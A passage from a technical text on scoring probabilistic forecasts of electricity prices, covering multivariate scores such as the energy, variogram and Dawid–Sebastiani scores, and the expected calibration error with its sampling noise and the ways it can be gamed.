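The retailer's risk changes far more. A retailer who buys one MWh every hour pays 24 times the day's average price, and a forecaster who ignores the correlations between hours understates the standard deviation of that average.

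| Correlation between every pair of 24 hours | Expected score of the true forecast | Extra cost of assuming independence | True standard deviation of the day's average, as a multiple of the forecast's |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 3.40 | 0.011 (0.3%) | 2.4 |
| 0.5 | 3.29 | 0.061 (1.9%) | 3.5 |
| 1 | 2.76 | 0.39 (14%) | 4.9 |

For comparison, a forecaster who gets the correlations of 0.2 right but is a tenth of a standard deviation too high in every hour scores 0.015 worse. This slight bias therefore worsens the score about as much as understating the risk of the whole day by a factor of more than two.

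The average squared distance between two independent outcomes is 2d, whatever the correlations are. Dependence only changes how much the squared distance varies around that average. The square root is almost a straight line over that range, so the average distance hardly changes.

Pinson and Tastu (2013), in *Discrimination ability of the Energy score*, made this weakness widely known with an experiment on two normal variables. They drew 1,000 outcomes from a known distribution and scored the true forecast and a wrong one, each represented by 1,000 draws. The largest penalty for a wrong correlation, about 7%, occurred when the variables were perfectly correlated and the forecast treated them as independent. When the true correlation was 0.8, the penalty was less than 4% for forecasting independence and less than 2% for forecasting a correlation of 0.4. The penalty also rose faster for overstating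 a correlation than for understating it, which gives forecasters less reason to move away from independence.

Pinson and Tastu also report that errors in the mean changed the score up to 50 times as much as errors in the variance. That ratio depends on how large they made the errors, and their errors in the mean went up to about 15 standard deviations. The results on correlation do not have this problem, because a correlation cannot exceed 1.

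### The variogram and Dawid–Sebastiani scores

Scheuerer and Hamill proposed the variogram score in 2015 to measure dependence more directly. It compares the differences between hours:

VS(F, x) = Σ (|x_i − x_j|^p − E|X_i − X_j|^p)²,

where the sum runs over all pairs of hours and p is usually 0.5, 1 or 2. If the prices at 6 pm and 7 pm tend to move together, the difference between them is usually small, and a forecast that treats them as independent expects too large a difference. Researchers can also weight the pairs, for example to emphasise neighbouring hours.

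In the two-hour example the true difference is always zero. The independent forecast gives a difference of €400 a probability of 0.18, so with p = 0.5 the average square root of the difference is 0.18 × √400 = 3.6. Counting the pair in both orders, the independent forecast scores 2 × 3.6² = 25.9 and the true forecast scores 0, a much clearer separation than 50.9 against 54.7.

However, the forecast of €80 in both hours for certain also scores 0, and so does the forecast in which every price is €100 too high. A constant added to every hour cancels in the differences, so the variogram score cannot detect a bias that is the same all day. *Proper Scoring Rules for Multivariate Probabilistic Forecasts based on Aggregation and Transformation* (Pic, Dombry and colleagues, 2024) describes the score as a sum of squared errors, each applied to one transformed pair of variables. A squared error depends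 only on the forecast's mean, so for each pair the variogram score depends only on the forecast's average of |X_i − X_j|^p. It is proper but not strictly proper. Pic and colleagues recommend using several scores with known strengths and limits, because no single score characterises a forecast completely.

The Dawid–Sebastiani score uses only the forecast's mean vector μ and its covariance matrix Σ, which contains the variances of the hours and the covariances between them:

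DS(F, x) = log det Σ + (x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ).

The first term is large when the forecast is spread out. The second measures how far the outcome lies from the mean, taking the forecast's variances and correlations into account. If prices are normal, the score equals the logarithmic score up to constants, and no score separates normal forecasts better. But two forecasts with the same mean and covariances get the same score, even if only one has spikes. The score also requires an invertible covariance matrix, so an ensemble must have at least 25 members for 24 hourly prices and at least 97 for 96 quarter-hourly ones. The true forecast in the two-hour example has no Dawid–Sebastiani score because its two prices are perfectly correlated.

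### Simulations that compare the scores

Ziel and Berk repeated the two-variable experiment with 512 outcomes and 16,384 draws per forecast and found the same small percentage increases in the energy score. When the true correlation was −0.8 and the forecast said 0.3, the energy score rose by only 5%, the variogram score by about 25% and the Dawid–Sebastiani score by about 175%.

Ziel and Berk object to drawing conclusions from these percentages. A small percentage difference in score can still separate two forecasts reliably if the difference is steady from one outcome to the next. Adding 100 to every score would shrink the percentages without affecting any comparison. They therefore use the Diebold–Mariano test, which divides the average difference between two forecasts' scores by its standard error. Values above about 2 are conventionally considered significant.

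By this measure the energy score did well. When the true correlation was 0, its test statistic reached about 4 at forecast correlations of 0.4 or higher and −0.5 or lower. The Dawid–Sebastiani score, which is ideal for normal data, reached that level at 0.4 and −0.4, and the variogram score did so at 0.6 and −0.5.

Their next experiment compared six wrong forecasts that all lost the same amount of likelihood. Two had shifted means, two had wrong variances and two had wrong correlations. The true correlation was 0.71. Over 256 outcomes, the average test statistics ranged from about 3 to 8 for the energy score, which detected every mistake, and from about 5 to 9 for the Dawid–Sebastiani score. The variogram score missed the shifts in the mean.

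Ziel and Berk also designed a score that multiplies the average CRPS by an energy score computed on the dependence structure alone. In the two-variable experiment, it raised the percentage change from 5% to about 12%. But in the experiment with six mistakes, its test statistics were about 2 to 5, lower than those of the ordinary energy score, so the higher percentages did not make it better at finding the true forecast.

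A third experiment resembles electricity prices more closely. In each round, one of three hours, chosen at random, had a spike of five standard deviations. One wrong forecast gave every hour the correct marginal distribution but let the spikes occur independently, so about 30% of its paths had no spike and 4% had three. Another was a normal distribution with the correct mean and covariances. With only 32 outcomes per test, the energy score's average test statistic was between about 4 and 14 for each of the seven wrong forecasts. The variogram and Dawid–Sebastiani scores each failed to distinguish some of them from the true distribution, and the CRPS could not detect the independent spikes.

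These results depend on large ensembles. In the same experiment, several comparisons became stable only with about 1,000 members, and for the two hardest forecasts even 16,384 may not have been enough. Ziel and Berk found published studies that used ensembles of 8, 19 and 51 members. The energy score also has the same upward bias as the ordinary CRPS. With 100 random members, the bias is three times as large as the increase in the score from ignoring correlations of 0.2 across 24 hours.

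Alexander, Coulon and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating the Discrimination Ability of Proper Multivariate Scoring Rules*, reached a less favourable conclusion with more realistic distributions. They used daily data on eight exchange rates, eight US interest rates and eight commodity indices, and fitted eight forecasting models to each set. On one date in each quarter, they treated each model in turn as the truth, drew 5,000 outcomes from it and scored all eight forecasts.

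Alexander and colleagues define the error rate as the share of individual outcomes for which a wrong model scores better than the true one. When the true model had time-varying volatility and correlation, the error rate was 31% to 32% for the variogram score with p = 0.5, 39% to 42% for the energy score and the variogram score with p = 1, and 50% to 54% for the variogram score with p = 2. When they averaged scores over only 100 outcomes instead of 5,000, the energy score sometimes ranked a clearly wrong model above the true one, although its ranking was mostly accurate.

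They also found that the eight wrong models' scores averaged 1.23 times the true model's under the energy score, and 2.79, 5.30 and 78.13 times under the variogram score with p = 0.5, 1 and 2. The variogram score with p = 2 had by far the largest ratio but also the most errors. It squares the differences between variables before comparing them, so a few extreme outcomes determine the average. This combination supports Ziel and Berk's objection to percentages, and Alexander and colleagues warn that a high ratio means little without a low error rate.

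The error rate is stronger evidence, and it favours the variogram score with p = 0.5. However, it counts narrow and wide losses equally, unlike a comparison of average scores. The competing models also differed in both their marginal distributions and their dependence, so the study measures how well a score identifies the right model overall, not how it responds to wrong dependence alone.

How many days a comparison needs is a question of statistical power, the probability that a test detects a difference that really exists. Marcotte, Zantedeschi and colleagues (2023), in *Regions of Reliability in the Evaluation of Multivariate Probabilistic Forecasts*, computed it for five scores, including the CRPS, the energy score, the variogram score and the Dawid–Sebastiani score, on 19 types of forecasting error. For each case they ran 1,000 trials in which they scored the wrong forecast and the true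 one on the same outcome. If the difference between the scores has mean m and standard deviation s, the average over n outcomes is approximately normal, and a test at the 5% level detects the error with probability

Φ(√n × m/s − 1.645).

To reach 80% power, n must be about 6.2 × (s/m)². If the standard deviation of the daily difference is five times its mean, 155 days are enough. If it is 20 times the mean, the test needs about 2,470 days, or nearly seven years of auctions.

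Marcotte and colleagues define a score's region of reliability as the combinations of dimension, number of outcomes and ensemble size for which its power reaches a chosen level. Under realistic conditions, all the scores they studied often failed to detect some basic errors, and they confirmed this pattern in three real-world settings. The earlier studies therefore disagree partly because their conditions differed. Ziel and Berk mostly used two or three variables and thousands of ensemble members, while a day of electricity prices has 24 or 96 variables and many published ensembles are small.

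### Three forecasts of German prices

Hirsch and Ziel (2026) test probabilistic forecasts on real electricity prices in *Probabilistic Forecasting for Day-ahead Electricity Prices, Battery Trading Strategies*. Their main model forecasts each hour of the German day-ahead auction with a Student's t-distribution, which has heavier tails than a normal one. The distribution's location depends on earlier prices, the weekday, the demand left after wind and solar output, and the costs of gas, coal and oil plants. The test period runs from 27 December 2018 to the end of 2023 and includes the energy crisis.

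Hirsch and Ziel then built three versions that differ only in the dependence between hours. The first treats the hours as independent. The second uses a single correlation matrix, estimated from past PIT values after converting them to a normal scale. The third estimates a separate matrix for each day of the week. To keep the hourly distributions identical, they gave all three versions the same sampled prices for each hour and changed only how those prices were combined into paths.

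The table also includes a simpler model, which adds the errors of whole past days to a point forecast. The variogram score uses p = 0.5. Lower values are better in every column.

| Forecast | CRPS | Energy score | Variogram score | Dawid–Sebastiani score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main model, independent hours | 10.769 | 65.03 | 3.273 | 150.6 |
| Main model, one correlation matrix | 10.769 | 62.73 | 2.595 | 116.3 |
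| Main model, a matrix for each weekday | 10.769 | 62.72 | 2.587 | 116.6 |
| Simpler model with past errors | 13.530 | 79.21 | 3.020 | 180.6 |

The CRPS is necessarily identical for the three versions of the main model. Replacing independence with one correlation matrix improves the energy score by 3.5%, the variogram score by 21% and the Dawid–Sebastiani score by 34 points. The energy score improves by much more than the 0.3% in the calculation with correlations of 0.2, which suggests that forecast errors in German prices are strongly correlated across the day.

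Hirsch and Ziel read the smaller change in the energy score as a possible sign that it is less sensitive to dependence. Ziel had criticised this kind of inference seven years earlier, in a paper with Berk. The percentages alone cannot show whether the energy score is less sensitive, because the Dawid–Sebastiani score is on a logarithmic scale and a percentage of it has no clear meaning. Its 34-point difference means that, if prices were normally distributed, the forecast with correlations would have given the actual prices a probability density nearly 30 million times as high on a typical day. A fair comparison of sensitivity would need the Diebold–Mariano statistics for each score on the same days.

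The energy score mostly rewards accuracy in the individual hours. The main model with independent hours scored 14.2 points better than the simpler model, and adding the correlations gained another 2.3 points.

The variogram score reverses one ranking. The simpler model scores 3.020, better than the 3.273 of the main model with independent hours, even though the simpler model's CRPS is 26% worse. The simpler model reuses the errors of whole past days, so its paths have a realistic shape, and this improves its variogram score by more than its less accurate hourly prices worsen it. A researcher who reported only the variogram score would choose the forecast with the worse distribution in the average hour.

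The scores differ too little between the correlation matrices to matter. The version with a matrix for each weekday is better by 0.01 on the energy score and slightly better on the variogram score, but worse by 0.3 on the Dawid–Sebastiani score. Hirsch and Ziel built the forecasts to study battery trading, where better scores did not always bring higher profits.

### Scaling and units

The energy score grows with the number of prices, because a longer vector has more errors to add up. For d independent standard normal prices, a forecast of the true distribution has an expected score of 0.56 with one price, 3.43 with 24 and 6.91 with 96. Scores for hourly and quarter-hourly prices are therefore not comparable.

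Some authors divide the energy score by √d, since it grows at roughly that rate. Ziel and Berk do this in their score for the dependence structure. In the normal example, this gives 0.70 for 24 prices and 0.71 for 96, which are comparable but still about 25% above the CRPS of a single price. Others average the CRPS over weighted sums of the prices, as in the argument for strict propriety, usually with a random sample of directions. The average over all directions equals the energy score divided by 6.08 for 24 prices, and in the normal example it is 0.56 for any number of prices.

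The same German forecast, from the main model with one correlation matrix, could thus have an energy score of 62.7, 12.8 or 10.3 in three different papers. Only 62.7 follows Gneiting and Raftery's definition. The other two are easy to confuse with the forecast's CRPS because they are close to its value of 10.8, but they measure something different.

Rescaling each hour's prices can change how models rank, whereas dividing every score by the same constant cannot. The distance adds up squares, so an evening hour whose errors have a standard deviation of €60 counts nine times as much in the squared distance as a night hour with a standard deviation of €20. Standardising each hour first gives night and evening hours equal weight, and a model that is good at night may then overtake one that is good in the evening. The score is then no longer in euros, and the scaling factors must come from data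 before the test period so that the outcomes being scored do not influence their own weights.

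## Calibration error

Researchers use the name expected calibration error (ECE) for two different measures, one for classifiers and one for predictive distributions. Both compare stated probabilities with observed frequencies and ignore sharpness.

### Two measures with one name

A classifier gives probabilities for a yes-or-no event or for several classes. To calculate its expected calibration error (ECE), we group the predictions by stated probability and average the absolute gaps between stated probability and observed frequency, weighted by group size. Suppose a model gives a daily probability that the 6 pm price will exceed €150. On 60 days it states 10%, and the price exceeds €150 on nine of them, or 15%. On 40 days it states 40%, and the price exceeds €150 on ten of them, or 25%. The ECE is 0.6 × 0.05 + 0.4 × 0.15 = 0.09.

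Most models state many different probabilities, so researchers sort them into bins. *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (2025), which scores forecasts of yes-or-no events, uses ten. Berta, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *V-ECE*, point out that the estimated error depends on the number of bins and tends to be too high. Chance alone produces some error, even for a perfect model. If a bin contains 20 events that each have a true probability of 50%, the observed share will differ from 50% by about nine percentage points on average.

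Kuleshov, Fenner and Ermon (2018), in *Accurate Uncertainties for Deep Learning Using Calibrated Regression*, applied the idea to forecasts of numerical quantities by comparing each quantile level with the share of outcomes at or below that quantile. Chung, Char and colleagues (2020), in *Beyond Pinball Loss*, average the absolute gaps:

ECE = (1/m) Σ |p̂_j − p_j|,

where p_j is one of m quantile levels and p̂_j is the observed share at that level. Lettner, El Ashhab and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the Performance–Efficiency Trade-off of Foundation Models in Probabilistic Electricity Price Forecasting*, apply this formula to German day-ahead prices, and ECE has this meaning from here on.

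The classifier's ECE compares outcomes only among days with similar stated probabilities. The ECE for distributions pools all days at each level, however different the forecasts were, so it is a weaker check.

### Five levels by hand

Suppose two models each forecast the 0.05, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 0.95 quantiles of the 6 pm price on 200 days. The table gives the share of prices at or below each forecast quantile.

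| Level | Model A: share | Model A: gap | Model B: share | Model B: gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.11 | 0.06 | 0.09 | 0.04 |
| 0.25 | 0.31 | 0.06 | 0.33 | 0.08 |
| 0.5 | 0.52 | 0.02 | 0.60 | 0.10 |
| 0.75 | 0.71 | 0.04 | 0.83 | 0.08 |
| 0.95 | 0.89 | 0.06 | 0.99 | 0.04 |
| Average gap (ECE) | | 0.048 | | 0.068 |

Too many prices fall below Model A's low quantiles and above its high ones, so its distributions are too narrow. Model B's quantiles are all too high.

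Other versions of the measure give different numbers for the same forecasts. Kuleshov and colleagues sum the squared gaps, with optional weights. Without weights, this gives 0.013 for model A and 0.026 for model B. These values are not comparable with an average of absolute gaps, because squaring emphasises large gaps and the sum grows with the number of levels.

Some researchers check central intervals instead. Model A's 50% interval, from the 0.25 to the 0.75 quantile, contains 40% of the prices, and its 90% interval contains 78%, so the average gap is 0.11. Model B's intervals contain exactly 50% and 90%, so it has no error on this measure even though its quantiles are all too high. Coverage error usually means the gap for a single interval, which is −12 percentage points for model A's 90% interval.

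In *Verification*, Thorarinsdottir and Schuhen (2017) describe the reliability index, which adds up the gaps between the bars of the PIT histogram and their ideal height. The index does not depend on the order of the bars. With ten bars, it is 1.8 whether all the PIT values fall in the fifth bar or the last, while the ECE is about 0.25 in the first case and 0.45 in the second.

### The area between the PIT curve and the diagonal

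An outcome is at or below the quantile at level τ exactly when its PIT value is at or below τ. The observed share at level τ is therefore the share of PIT values up to τ. Plotted against τ, these shares form the cumulative curve of the PIT, H(τ), which lies on the diagonal if the forecast is perfectly calibrated. With a dense, evenly spaced grid of levels, the ECE becomes the area between the two lines:

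ECE = ∫₀¹ |H(τ) − τ| dτ.

Dheur and Ben Taieb (2023), in *A Large-Scale Study of Probabilistic Calibration in Neural Network Regression*, call this quantity the probabilistic calibration error. They identify it as the 1-Wasserstein distance between the PIT values and the uniform distribution, which is the average distance the PIT values would have to move to become uniform. The version with squared gaps is the Cramér–von Mises distance.

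If H stays on one side of the diagonal, the ECE equals the distance between the average PIT value and 0.5. This happens when a forecast is consistently too high or too low. If H crosses the diagonal, the ECE is larger than that distance.

A forecast that states a single price with certainty has all its quantiles at that price. If that price is the median, half of the outcomes fall below the quantile at every level τ, so the ECE is the average of |0.5 − τ|. This is 0.25 over all levels from 0 to 1, 0.22 over the nine deciles and 0.28 over the five levels above.

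The maximum ECE is 0.5. The average distance from a PIT value z to a uniformly random point between 0 and 1 is (z² + (1 − z)²)/2, which is at most 0.5, so the PIT values never have to move further than that on average to become uniform. The ECE reaches 0.5 when every outcome falls below its whole predictive distribution, or every outcome falls above it.

For normal distributions, the values in between have simple formulas. If the mean is right and the forecast's standard deviation is s times the true one, the ECE is |arctan(1/s)/π − ¼|. If only the mean is wrong, by δ standard deviations, it is |Φ(δ/√2) − ½|.

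| Forecast | ECE |
|---|---|
| True distribution | 0 |
| Mean too high by 0.1 standard deviations | 0.028 |
| Standard deviation 20% too small | 0.035 |
| Standard deviation half the true one | 0.102 |
| Standard deviation twice the true one | 0.102 |
| Mean too high by 0.5 standard deviations | 0.138 |
| Single price at the median, stated with certainty | 0.25 |
| Every outcome below the whole distribution | 0.5 |

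The ECE of a forecast that is far too wide also approaches 0.25, because all its PIT values are close to 0.5. The ECE therefore doesn't distinguish overconfidence from excessive caution, but the PIT histogram does.

### The noise floor

Even a perfectly calibrated forecast has an ECE above zero on real data. With n independent outcomes, the share of outcomes at or below the quantile at level τ has a standard deviation of √(τ(1 − τ)/n). The average absolute deviation of a normal variable is √(2/π) times its standard deviation. Averaged over all levels, √(τ(1 − τ)) is π/8, the area of a half-disc with radius ½. The expected ECE is therefore approximately

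√(2/π) × (π/8)/√n = 0.313/√n.

A perfectly calibrated forecast has an expected ECE of 0.016 for 365 independent outcomes and 0.057 for 30. The standard deviation of the ECE is about 0.136/√n for n outcomes, or 0.007 for 365, so a perfectly calibrated forecast could have an ECE of 0.03 after a year of daily outcomes.

Sampling noise inflates low calibration errors more than high ones. When a quantile is badly wrong, chance makes the measured gap larger in some samples and smaller in others, but when the quantile is right, any chance deviation adds to the error. *A Novel Framework for Uncertainty Quantification via Proper Scores* (2025) likewise found that, in simulated classifiers, the measured ECE was more biased for better-calibrated models. Comparing a model tested for a month with one tested for a year is therefore misleading, especially if both are well calibrated, because the shorter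 test has more noise.

Dheur and Ben Taieb accounted for this by simulating a perfectly calibrated model for comparison. They tested neural networks on 57 datasets of 135 to 50,000 examples and kept a tenth of each dataset for testing. By the formula above, the noise floor is about 0.08 for the smallest test set and 0.004 for the largest. They concluded that the networks were miscalibrated on a significant number of datasets, but their account of the test is inconsistent. They report a p-value of zero for most datasets, yet they also write that the test rejected calibration for only 11 of the 57.

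### Why 8,760 hours are not 8,760 outcomes

A year's 8,760 hourly prices would put the noise floor at 0.003 if they were independent. But the auction sets each day's 24 prices together, so a forecaster cannot use one hour's price to correct the forecast for the next. If the wind is weaker than expected, prices are likely to be above their forecast medians in many hours at once. Gneiting and colleagues note that the PIT values of ideal k-step-ahead forecasts can be dependent when they are up to k − 1 steps apart. For an ideal forecaster, PIT values from different days are independent, because each day's prices are public before the next auction.

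The size of the effect depends on the correlation ρ between the price in one hour being below its quantile and the price in another hour of the same day being below its own. If ρ is the same for every pair of hours, the 24 prices contain as much information about calibration as 24/(1 + 23ρ) independent prices.

| Correlation ρ | Equivalent number of independent outcomes in a year | Expected ECE of a perfectly calibrated forecast |
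|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8,760 | 0.003 |
| 0.2 | 1,564 | 0.008 |
| 0.5 | 701 | 0.012 |
| 1 | 365 | 0.016 |

Using quarter-hourly prices hardly helps, since neighbouring quarter-hours are even more alike. Computing a separate ECE for each hour of the day and averaging the 24 results does not lower the floor either, because each has an expected value of 0.016. Real forecasts can also err in the same direction for weeks, for example after a jump in gas prices, and then even the days are not independent.

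Lettner and colleagues tested their models on German prices for 2024 and obtained ECEs between 0.042 and 0.150. These values all exceed the 0.03 that a perfectly calibrated forecast might reach by chance with one independent outcome per day, so miscalibration is the more likely explanation. If the forecasts were normal distributions and only their widths were wrong, an ECE of 0.042 would correspond to a standard deviation 23% too small, and 0.150 to one about a third of the true value. A gap of 0.004 is too small to rank two models, such as the medium and large versions of the pretrained model Moirai, which scored 0.042 and 0.046 after fine-tuning.

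### Bad forecasts with a good ECE

The ECE is not a proper score, and a forecaster who knows nothing about electricity can get an almost perfect value. On day t of the year, this forecaster gives a probability of (t − 0.5)/365 to a price of −€10,000 and the remaining probability to a price of €10,000. The actual price always lies between the two, so the PIT value is (t − 0.5)/365. Over the year the PIT values are evenly spaced between 0 and 1, and the ECE is 0.0007. A forecaster who states the true distribution every day can expect an ECE of 0.016.

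A forecaster who has been honest so far can also improve their ECE by misstating what they believe. Suppose the price was at or below the stated median on 120 of the first 200 days, or 60%. If the forecaster states the true median on the remaining 165 days, the share at the end of the year will be about 55%. If the forecaster states the 0.38 quantile as the median instead, the share will be about 50% and the gap will disappear. The pinball loss would penalise this, because it scores each day separately.

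Kuleshov et al. and Chung et al. point out that a climatological forecast is also calibrated. On the power market, however, it would be the same for a sunny public holiday at 1 pm as for a windless winter evening.

Hamill's forecaster, who picks at random among three wrong forecasts, would also go undetected. Gneiting and colleagues calculate that this forecaster's PIT curve deviates from the diagonal by at most 0.0032 at any level. The noise floor falls to that size only after about 10,000 independent outcomes, or 27 years of daily forecasts.

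Errors in opposite directions cancel when researchers pool hours or seasons. If a model's forecasts are half a standard deviation too high at 1 pm and half a standard deviation too low at 7 pm, the ECE is 0.138 for each hour but only 0.019 when the hours are pooled. For normal distributions with equal and opposite biases, the pooled ECE is exactly the square of the ECE for each hour, so moderate errors barely show in the pooled value.

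Errors in forecast width can cancel completely. In the earlier example of volatile and calm days, the ECE is 0.05 on each type of day but zero overall.

Electricity prices behave differently at different hours of the day, so a single ECE for the whole year cannot show whether a model that is calibrated on average is also calibrated in the evening. Lettner and colleagues report that the shape of their PIT histograms varies with the hour being forecast, but they print the histograms for only one of the 24 hours. Checks on extreme prices need separate methods.

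### Calibration within groups

One remedy is to require calibration within groups of days or hours. Chung and colleagues distinguish several degrees of strictness. The least strict is average calibration, which the ECE measures. Group calibration requires average calibration within each group that the researcher chooses in advance, such as each of the 24 hours of the day. Adversarial group calibration requires it within every group that has a positive probability of occurring. Individual calibration requires every forecast to give the true quantiles, which no finite dataset can verify without further assumptions.

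A perfectly calibrated forecast has a higher expected ECE in smaller groups. Splitting a year of hourly prices by hour and day of the week gives 168 groups of about 52 prices, and the expected ECE in each is 0.043 even if the forecast is perfectly calibrated. The largest of the 168 ECEs will be considerably higher than that by chance, so researchers need to compare it with the largest group ECE of a simulated calibrated forecast.

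In *Investigating Calibration Challenges in Probabilistic Electricity Price Forecasting*, Lettner, El Ashhab and Schäfer (2026) trained a model on a calibration loss in batches grouped by weekday and hour, to improve calibration within those groups. The ECE was 0.274 with the grouping and 0.273 without it. They reported only the ECE over the whole test set, which would not reveal an improvement within the groups.

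### Conditional calibration

Groups based on the calendar require information from outside the forecast. Gneiting and Resin (2021), in *Regression Diagnostics meets Forecast Evaluation*, define the groups by what the forecaster stated. They set out several notions of conditional calibration:

- A forecast is quantile calibrated if its quantiles hold for each value the forecaster states. Among all days with a 0.75 quantile of €130, for example, the price is at or below €130 on 75%.
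- A forecast is threshold calibrated if its probabilities hold at every price. Among all days with a stated 30% chance of a price at or below zero, for example, this happens on 30%.
- A forecast is auto-calibrated if, among all days with the same predictive distribution, the outcomes follow that distribution.

Threshold calibration requires that, for every possible price, the forecast probability of an outcome at or below that price be calibrated in the same sense as a classifier's probability. Auto-calibration is the strictest of the three. It implies the other two and a flat PIT histogram, but forecasts can have a flat PIT histogram without satisfying any of the three.

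Gneiting and Resin give an example of how large the difference can be. They divide the possible prices into a low, a middle and a high range of equal width. Each day the forecaster gives one range a probability of 50% and the other two 25% each. Each range gets the 50% on a third of the days.

| Favourite range | Stated probabilities (low, middle, high) | True probabilities (low, middle, high) |
|---|---|---|
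| Low | 50%, 25%, 25% | 50%, 10%, 40% |
| Middle | 25%, 50%, 25% | 10%, 80%, 10% |
| High | 25%, 25%, 50% | 40%, 10%, 50% |

All three forecasts are wrong, yet over all days the PIT values are uniform, the ECE is zero, and the average of the stated distributions matches the long-run distribution of prices. The error appears if we look only at the days when the forecast made the middle range the most likely, because the price then falls in that range 80% of the time instead of 50%.

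An auto-calibrated forecast is not necessarily informative. The climatological forecaster, for example, is auto-calibrated because it always states the same distribution, which the outcomes follow in the long run.

Gneiting and Resin therefore split the average score into three parts:

average score = miscalibration − discrimination + uncertainty.

The classifier in the example above has a Brier score, the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 or 0), of 0.1620. Replacing its stated 10% and 40% with the observed 15% and 25% lowers the score to 0.1515, so miscalibration accounts for 0.0105. Stating the overall frequency of 19% every day would score 0.1539, which is the uncertainty. The recalibrated forecasts score 0.0024 lower than that, and this difference is the discrimination, or the value of telling risky days from safe ones. The model's original probabilities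 score worse than a constant 19% because its miscalibration is larger than its discrimination.

For quantile forecasts, the same split works with the pinball loss. Gneiting and Resin find the recalibrated values with isotonic regression, which fits the best curve that never decreases. Berta and colleagues also measure the calibration error of classifiers as the improvement from recalibration. They fit the recalibration on one part of the data and evaluate it on another. Their estimate is too low on average, so a clearly positive value is good evidence of miscalibration.

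### Calibration of a whole day

A forecast can be calibrated in each of the 24 hours and still get the dependence between them wrong. Checking calibration for a whole day is harder because a vector of prices has no natural rank. An early solution ranks each vector, forecast or observed, by counting how many of the others are no higher than it in any hour. With 24 hours, hardly any vector is at or below another in every hour, so most of them tie. Allen, Ziegel and Ginsbourger (2023), in *Assessing the calibration of multivariate probabilistic forecasts*, point out that breaking the ties at random then produces a flat histogram for almost any forecast.

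One recommended approach is to reduce each path of 24 hourly prices to a single number with a clear meaning, using a pre-rank function. This could be the average price, the variance across the day, or a measure of how similar neighbouring hours are. The forecaster applies the function to the actual prices and to every member of the ensemble, then finds the rank of the actual value among the members' values. A retailer might choose the day's average price, and a battery operator might choose the difference between the evening and midday prices.

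In the earlier example with a correlation of 0.2 between all 24 hours, a forecaster who treats the hours as independent has an ECE of zero in every hour and an energy score only 0.3% worse than the true forecast's. But this forecaster understates the standard deviation of the day's average by a factor of 2.4, so the ECE of the day's average is 0.12. The noise floor for 60 days is 0.04, so two months of auctions would be enough to reveal the error.

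Each pre-rank function detects only some errors. Thorarinsdottir and Schuhen warn that positive and negative biases in different hours can cancel when the method averages the ranks of the individual hours. Hours with larger price swings dominate an average, so Allen and colleagues suggest standardising the hours first, using either past data or a method that treats the outcome and the ensemble members alike. They also recommend using several simple pre-rank functions rather than one meant to capture everything.

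In *Calibrated Multivariate Distributional Regression with Pre-Rank Regularization*, Laajil, Zhalieva and colleagues (2026) compute the ECE, which they call probabilistic calibration error, separately for each pre-rank function. They show why this is needed with a model that is well calibrated in each variable but strongly miscalibrated in the dependence between variables. They also propose a new pre-rank function that projects the outcome onto the directions in which the forecast varies most. In their simulations with normal distributions, it detected errors in the mean, the variance and the correlations. For electricity prices, the first of these directions would probably be close to the general price level of the day.

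An ordinary statistical test requires forecasters to fix the length of the evaluation period in advance. If they instead check calibration every day until a result is significant, they get too many false alarms. Allen and colleagues avoid this problem by using e-values. An e-value is a non-negative number whose expected value is at most 1 if the forecast is calibrated. If each day's e-value satisfies this condition given everything that happened before, the forecaster can multiply the e-values day by day and reject calibration if the product ever reaches 20. The chance of ever rejecting a calibrated forecast is then at most 5%. Testing several pre-rank functions at once requires a higher threshold.

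## Why the scores rank forecasts differently

A forecaster can ignore available information or misstate the uncertainty that remains. The CRPS and the ECE weight these two errors very differently. Errors in the forecast dependence between hours affect the energy score but not the CRPS or the ECE. A model with normal distributions is simple enough to show these differences exactly.

### One signal and five forecasters

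In the simulation by Gneiting and colleagues, a signal m stands for everything that anyone could know in advance. The signal comes from the standard normal distribution, N(0, 1), and the outcome comes from N(m, 1), which has mean m and variance 1. A forecaster who sees m and states N(m, s²) has the correct mean, and s is the ratio of the stated standard deviation to the true one.

The distance formula gives the expected CRPS. The difference between a draw from the forecast and the outcome is normal with variance 1 + s², and the difference between two draws has variance 2s². The absolute value of a normal variable with mean zero averages √(2/π) times its standard deviation, so

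expected CRPS = √(1 + s²) × √(2/π) − s/√π.

The ECE is |¼ − arctan(s)/π|, as it is for any normal forecast with the right mean but the wrong width. The table also includes the logarithmic score, defined here as the negative logarithm of the forecast density at the outcome. Lower is better in every column.

| Forecast | Expected CRPS | ECE | Expected logarithmic score |
|---|---|---|---|
| N(m, 1), the truth (s = 1) | 0.564 | 0 | 1.42 |
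| N(m, 0.25), too narrow (s = 0.5) | 0.610 | 0.102 | 2.23 |
| N(m, 4), too wide (s = 2) | 0.656 | 0.102 | 1.74 |
| m for certain (s = 0) | 0.798 | 0.25 | infinite |
| N(0, 2), climatological | 0.798 | 0 | 1.77 |

The climatological forecaster, who ignores the signal, ties for first place on the ECE and for last place on the CRPS. Stating the signal as a certainty gives the same CRPS but the worst ECE in the table. The forecasts that are too narrow and too wide by a factor of two tie on the ECE, but the narrow one is clearly better on the CRPS and clearly worse on the logarithmic score. The narrow forecast has a worse logarithmic score than even the climatological forecast, although the CRPS and the logarithmic score are both strictly proper.

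The tie at 0.798 is exact, and N(m, 8) shares it, because the formula equals √(2/π) at both s = 0 and s = 2√2. The CRPS alone therefore doesn't distinguish a forecast with no spread (ECE 0.25), a perfectly calibrated forecast that ignores the signal (ECE 0), and a forecast that uses the signal but is almost three times too wide (ECE 0.142).

The point forecast and the climatological forecast have the same CRPS because the signal explains exactly half of the variance of the outcomes. If the signal has variance v instead of 1, the climatological forecast scores √((1 + v)/π) and the point forecast still scores √(2/π). The point forecast therefore has the better CRPS when the signal explains more than half of the variance. Much of the variation in electricity prices is predictable, so a good point forecast could easily beat a calibrated climatological forecast on the CRPS.

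Under the CRPS, more information can thus make up for worse calibration. A perfectly calibrated forecaster who sees only a part of the signal that accounts for a share r of its variance forecasts a normal distribution with variance 2 − r and has an expected CRPS of √((2 − r)/π). To match the narrow forecast's 0.610, this forecaster must see 83% of the signal's variance. To match the wide forecast's 0.656, 65% is enough. The ECE allows no such trade-off, because a calibrated forecaster scores zero whatever r is.

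### Why the CRPS is more lenient towards narrow forecasts

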